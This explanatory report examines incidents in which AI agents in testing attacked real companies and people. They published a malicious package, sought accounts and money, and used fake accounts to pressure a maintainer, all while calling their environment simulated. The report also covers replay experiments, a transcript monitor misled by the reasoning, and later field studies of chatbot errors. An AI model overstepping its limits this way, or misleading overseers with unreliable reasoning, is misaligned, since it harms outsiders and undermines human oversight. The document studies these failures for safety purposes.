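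Even in July, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5's conduct fell short regardless of what the model believed. Mythos 5 had spent most of its run trying to get the accounts needed to publish the package, and had looked for money to pay for a phone number. A human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise.

Outside critics mostly blamed the people running the tests. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security welcomed the disclosure but was concerned that nobody seemed to have monitored the tests as they ran (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). He also asked who is responsible when an agent causes harm. Kok Tin Gan of the security firm NyxLab said that an agent free to choose its methods will predictably do things its operators didn't intend (quoted in Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models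 hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain, because one partner had built all the tests involved.

These criticisms explain why the models could reach real systems, but not why they misread what they found there.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic withdrew its July explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. That explanation had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Its new explanation is that the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It also released the transcript of the Mythos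 5 run so others can check its reading of that case.

To test for bias, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as real after 1% of actions, treated it as simulated after 72%, and did not address whether it was real after 27%.

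This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies saw the evidence but not the earlier context, which included the prompt's assurance that everything was simulated. That assurance was a legitimate reason for doubt. The copies also answered a direct question, while the original model had to raise the subject itself. But the gap is very large, and other results are harder to explain this way.

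Anthropic paused the transcript at many points during the run and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it said yes up to 88% of the time. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online at around action 1,400, although the evidence hadn't become weaker. The share rose again to about 40% after the software replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary, but it had fallen after an earlier summary.

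The model also changed its estimates when questioned. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it cut the figure to between 1% and 2%. Even a 5% chance would have been a good reason to stop, because an outsider would be harmed if the model was wrong.

### Changing what the models saw

Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. If a false belief caused the harmful actions, correcting the belief should prevent them:

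| Model | Change to the transcript | Carried on without the change | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | 94.5% | 100% |
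| Research model | Reasoning that began by stating that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |

(The rows aren't comparable across models. For Opus 4.7, for example, reading public pages counts as carrying on.)

With the stronger signs, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, when it was about to commit to its plan. Its actions hardly changed. Only a line stating outright that the server was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to publish it.

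Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it had permission to access the system. It claimed to have permission 75% of the time, though it said the company was real 89% of the time when asked. Evidence about permission therefore made a difference, while evidence that the company was real did not. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, the model always conceded that it had none, but it considered ownership or permission in its own reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

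The research model had tried harder to find out where it was. It used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real and decided that it was in a replica of the entire internet. Some evidence supported this, such as implausibly fast replies. But a separate copy judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. In 75% of replays of this stage, the model concluded that it was in a simulation.

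The replays make the agent's later decision to stop much less reassuring. From the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If the chances aren't independent, it might never stop. But when Anthropic let it abandon the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target, so the pressure to finish an impossible task evidently contributed to the intrusion.

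The seventh run, from January 2026, supports this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but couldn't because of a fault in the testing software. It tried seven more times during the run, which also ended in an attack on an outside system. The model never called the environment simulated in its reasoning. It assumed that the machines it had found were part of the exercise, and questioned this assumption in only 1% of its reasoning steps.

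A model's own recent actions can also outweigh what it has just read. Anthropic inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 could interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% of the time with one turn in between, and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models it studied closely.

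It is less clear whether Mythos 5 had some internal representation of the truth. Anthropic looked for one with a tool that translates a network's activity into sentences. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation contained signs that the environment was real. Such tools can confabulate, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. A false account of the situation can also mislead an overseer. A second model, which Anthropic uses to review transcripts for dangerous behaviour, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

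METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. It had apparently not published its findings by early November 2026. Its 5 November report covers Anthropic's use of AI in research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation.

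### A real person taken for part of a test

A misleading prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 made a similar mistake in a test where internet access was intentional. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran this test in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. He refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

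The programmer Simon Willison found this entirely unsurprising, since AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Those conditions explain how the model could make the attempt, and perhaps why it did. But the model also reasoned inconsistently about who was real. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), it called the project's maintainers part of the simulation but described other users in the same conversation as real people.

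Anthropic's replays of this case again suggest that timing matters. With a warning about harm to real people added to its notes before the attack began, the model attacked in 13% of replays, down from 83% without the warning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real.

AISI got a less encouraging result. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI edited a summary of the model's earlier actions to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall. The two teams may have intervened at different stages of the attack, or one may have given a stronger warning. AISI also found that the model's invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that people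 were simulated. Ordinary confusion should sometimes make the model mistake simulated people for real ones, so this is good evidence of bias.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe AISI's experiments in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked even when, asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. They therefore recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model says it is in a simulation. An attack in an actual simulation harms nobody, and a model that says so is right, which is a possible objection to this recommendation. The objection is weaker if the model would have attacked anyway, or if its reasoning would have led it to the same conclusion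 in a real system.

### How often models misjudge their situation

None of these cases shows how often agents make this mistake in ordinary use. The closest evidence comes from replays in which Anthropic gave nine models the same transcripts and asked, just before a decisive step, whether the systems were real. On the Mythos 5 and research model transcripts, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 answered yes between about 0% and 22% of the time. The newer Mythos 5.1 answered yes about 65% of the time on one and 79% on the other. On the Opus 4.7 transcript, nearly every model almost always answered yes. The error rate evidently depends heavily on the case, and Anthropic had chosen these cases because something had gone wrong in them.

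The opposite mistake, taking a test for real use, seldom leads to an incident report because it usually makes a model more careful. In simulated versions of the hacking incidents, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation. They were therefore less often right about where they were, but also did less harm. The results of these tests, and of others in which a model could finish a coding task only by probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment, were:

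| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the boundary in a coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model believed the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. These results fit the idea that the belief makes harmful actions more likely, but the belief could also be an excuse the model produces once it is inclined to act. The experiments with altered evidence suggest that excuse-making is at least part of the explanation for Mythos 5.

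The July report cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because only the most recent of the three had stopped. The table gives that idea mixed support. Attempts to cross the boundary mostly declined in newer models, but in the hacking exercise Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These rates come from an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often such actions would occur in real use.

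The cause of Mythos 5's unusually poor results is also uncertain. Much of its training took place in simulated environments, where it is correct to conclude that a website is fake. Anthropic suspects that this may have taught its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. This became rarer as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic found no single root cause.

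A controlled comparison gives firmer evidence that more training on respecting limits might help. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that teach this, including impossible tasks where only giving up earns a reward. This version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

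Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A model that recognises a test may behave well because of it, but Mythos 5 used its belief that it was in a test to justify attacks. Good behaviour in a simulation is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also know what situation the model believes it is in, and the incidents show that its written reasoning is an unreliable guide to that belief.

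## Field studies of errors in use

Field studies are a better guide than the hacking incidents to how often errors occur in ordinary use. In most of them, researchers ask commercial products realistic questions and check the answers. In one medical trial, researchers also measured whether people made better decisions with a model's help. The results depend on the whole product, including its search system, and on what users type and what they do with the answers.

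### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest of these studies, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated the 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 for accuracy, sources, context, added opinions, and whether they separated fact from opinion.

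They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. The most common significant issues concerned sources (31% of answers), such as citing no source or one that didn't support the answer. Accuracy came next (20%), followed by missing context (14%).

Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes a Polish replication with 60 questions per assistant, which the readership research company PBC presented in January 2026. The shares of answers with a significant issue were:

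| Assistant | EBU and BBC, any issue | EBU and BBC, sourcing | Polish study, any issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 57% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 55% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| All answers | 45% | 31% | 46% |

The totals differ by only one percentage point, but this is partly a coincidence, because ChatGPT did much worse in the Polish study and Gemini much better. The Polish researchers also used different material. Significant issues were more common in answers on topics from luxury women's magazines (67%) and specialist magazines (60%) than in answers on topics from national newspapers (33%). With 60 answers per assistant, each assistant's figure has a margin of error of up to 13 points.

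The four assistants in the EBU and BBC study had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini ranked last overall because of problems with its sources. Many factual errors were outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Excluding sourcing issues, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

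The headline figure of 45% includes true answers with bad citations, so it is not the share of answers that were false. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible, which gave the assistants another way to fail. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The products have changed since the study. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the BBC had adjusted its methods and mostly switched from paid to free versions.

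### Finding the right article

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested newer products on fresher news. For 14 days in February 2026, they had Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions about details in each day's BBC articles in six languages. They put the 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search. Four answered more than 90% correctly, GPT-5 answered 85%, and the older GPT-4o mini answered 69%.

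These scores are probably higher than the accuracy users would experience. In a one-day trial, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer without seeing the five options. Models given the options but no web search still chose correctly 51% to 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The events had happened after the models' training cutoffs, so the options themselves evidently helped a lot in identifying the right answers.

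Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 wrong answers and found that most came from searching. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find material that was relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had relied on a source about the same topic that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. Three language models assigned these categories and agreed unanimously on just 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but failed searches were far more common than misreadings.

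One question came from a Hindi article that reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language sources put the figure at 10% to 12%, and a chatbot that relied on them got the question wrong. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any other source.

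Search also makes answers depend on which websites a chatbot can read. In Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*, McGill University researchers say that during a recent provincial election, almost all of Quebec's newsrooms were blocking chatbots from collecting their articles. In the last three weeks of the campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from an error-filled hobby website built with AI. Better knowledge from training couldn't have replaced the missing news, but a more cautious system could have avoided relying on the website or declined to answer.

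Users' mistakes can also mislead a chatbot. When Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in a question to make its premise subtly false, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, depending on the chatbot. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false premise 64% of the time. People who half remember a news story could easily ask such questions.

### Voting rules and deadlines

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 5.1% of the answers collected in October contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. Claude gave such answers to about one in three of these questions, Copilot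 to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the test through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may be inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and got similar results.

A second study found a far higher error rate. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of election answers from eight models. The news agency that publicised the study didn't say how many questions Forum AI asked or how it graded the answers, so it is unclear from these reports why the two rates differ so much.

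Error rates also give trivial and serious errors equal weight. When asked for the deadline to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November, a week too late. A voter who trusted that answer would have lost the chance to vote by post. In the same study, Claude described a congressman as a former school superintendent, a post someone else had held. That error is embarrassing but much less likely to keep anyone from voting.

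Most studies ask each question once, which can hide how much the answers vary. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right and that the chatbots resisted well-established misinformation. But several chatbots changed their answer about when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they said 2025, when the women's team won the European title, and on others they said 2022. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, was most concerned that the chatbots gave right, outdated and wrong answers in the same confident tone.

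### Invented cases in court

Lawyers can look up whether a case exists, yet some file documents that cite cases a chatbot made up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings, called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, usually fake citations, though Charlotin makes an exception for some rulings by judges who may have used AI.

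In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 decisions, 90% of them from that year. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a blog post, gave 1,545 on 4 June 2026. By 12 October the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The total grew by about five cases a day both before and after June, though this rate also reflects how quickly Charlotin finds decisions.

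None of these totals is an error rate. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so 2,184 could be a large share of them or a tiny one. The total would also rise if courts checked more citations, even if the models and the lawyers were no worse.

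Tests of the tools do give error rates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that look up documents still confabulated 17% to 33% of the time. GPT-5.2 with search had a slightly higher error rate on HalluHard's legal questions. But these rates cover a tool's output before anyone checks it, while the database records errors that the person filing the document didn't catch.

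Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that such filings continue despite court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers.

### A trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people did with a model's output, whereas the studies of news, elections and law mostly examine the output itself. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to list conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

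Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each group.

When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action but significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the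 assisted participants named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the information was lost. The models had named at least one relevant condition in the following share of cases:

| Situation | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model receives the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talks to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

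The drop between the rows occurred largely because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. For example, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

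Participants' final answers were right less than 34.5% of the time, and the drop from the second row to these answers was even larger for all three models. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they were hardly better at picking out the good suggestions than chance. Even when a model names the right condition, someone without medical training may be unable to tell it from the wrong ones suggested with it.

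All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants weren't ill, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would, and they could report only what was in the scenario. Still, the control group faced the same artificial task and did no worse.

### What benchmarks predicted

Bean and colleagues checked whether ordinary tests would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 multiple-choice questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario where the people using it scored below 20%. The benchmark scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients got better results than the real people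 did, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results.

Benchmarks predict some errors in use. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study, like HalluHard's judge, found many citations to real sources that didn't support the claim. The news assistants also rarely declined to answer, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring would suggest. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (about 0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round.

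Other errors arise from conditions that most benchmarks leave out. A benchmark question usually contains all the information a model needs and no false assumptions. In real use, a patient may not mention the decisive symptom, a voter may misremember a news story, and a publisher may block the only good source. Developers can test for each of these conditions, as Suzgun and colleagues did with false premises, but the Oxford trial suggests that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones.

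### Trust and checking

Many people trust these products more than the error rates justify. The EBU and BBC cite a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Some people use AI tools even though they distrust them. Infobae cites a survey in which two in five Americans had looked for election information with AI tools, but only 40% trusted the tools on when, where and how to vote.

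Few users seem to check answers against their sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The share who check most answers is probably lower, because people may misreport their habits and can click a link without checking the claim.

Citations can make an answer more convincing. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which people's trust in AI answers depended on the news brands cited. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relation between how often a chatbot cites sources and how accurate it is. They compared only six chatbots, too few to detect a moderate relation, but GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and still ranked fifth for accuracy.

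Expert users don't reliably correct a model either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. The doctors must have rejected some correct answers or failed to get them from the model. These studies of diagnosis don't show how often an agent makes mistakes in a company or public office, where there may be nobody reviewing each step.

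People can probably check an AI's answer best when they have something independent to compare it with. A lawyer can look up a citation, and a voter can visit the election office's website. The participants in the medical trial had to judge from the conversation, and one explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed pretty confident. Another took a more useful approach, withholding some information and later using it to test the model's suggestions.

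### Whether people are better off

An error rate alone can't show whether a product does more harm than good, because people also make mistakes without it. A search engine may return an equally outdated page, and a friend may remember the wrong deadline. The Oxford trial is informative because it had a control group, and its result was unfavourable to the models. The study of doctors' diagnoses found a small benefit.

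Some evidence from the news is also favourable. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". Accuracy on recent events has also improved a great deal. Suzgun and colleagues note that the best systems with search scored roughly 60% on a similar news quiz in 2022 and about 95% on their own questions in 2026, although the two tests differ. A chatbot with search may now be a good way to find a fact quickly about a well-covered story. The case for using one is weaker for local news in Hindi, a voting deadline or a set of symptoms, where a wrong answer is either more likely or more harmful.
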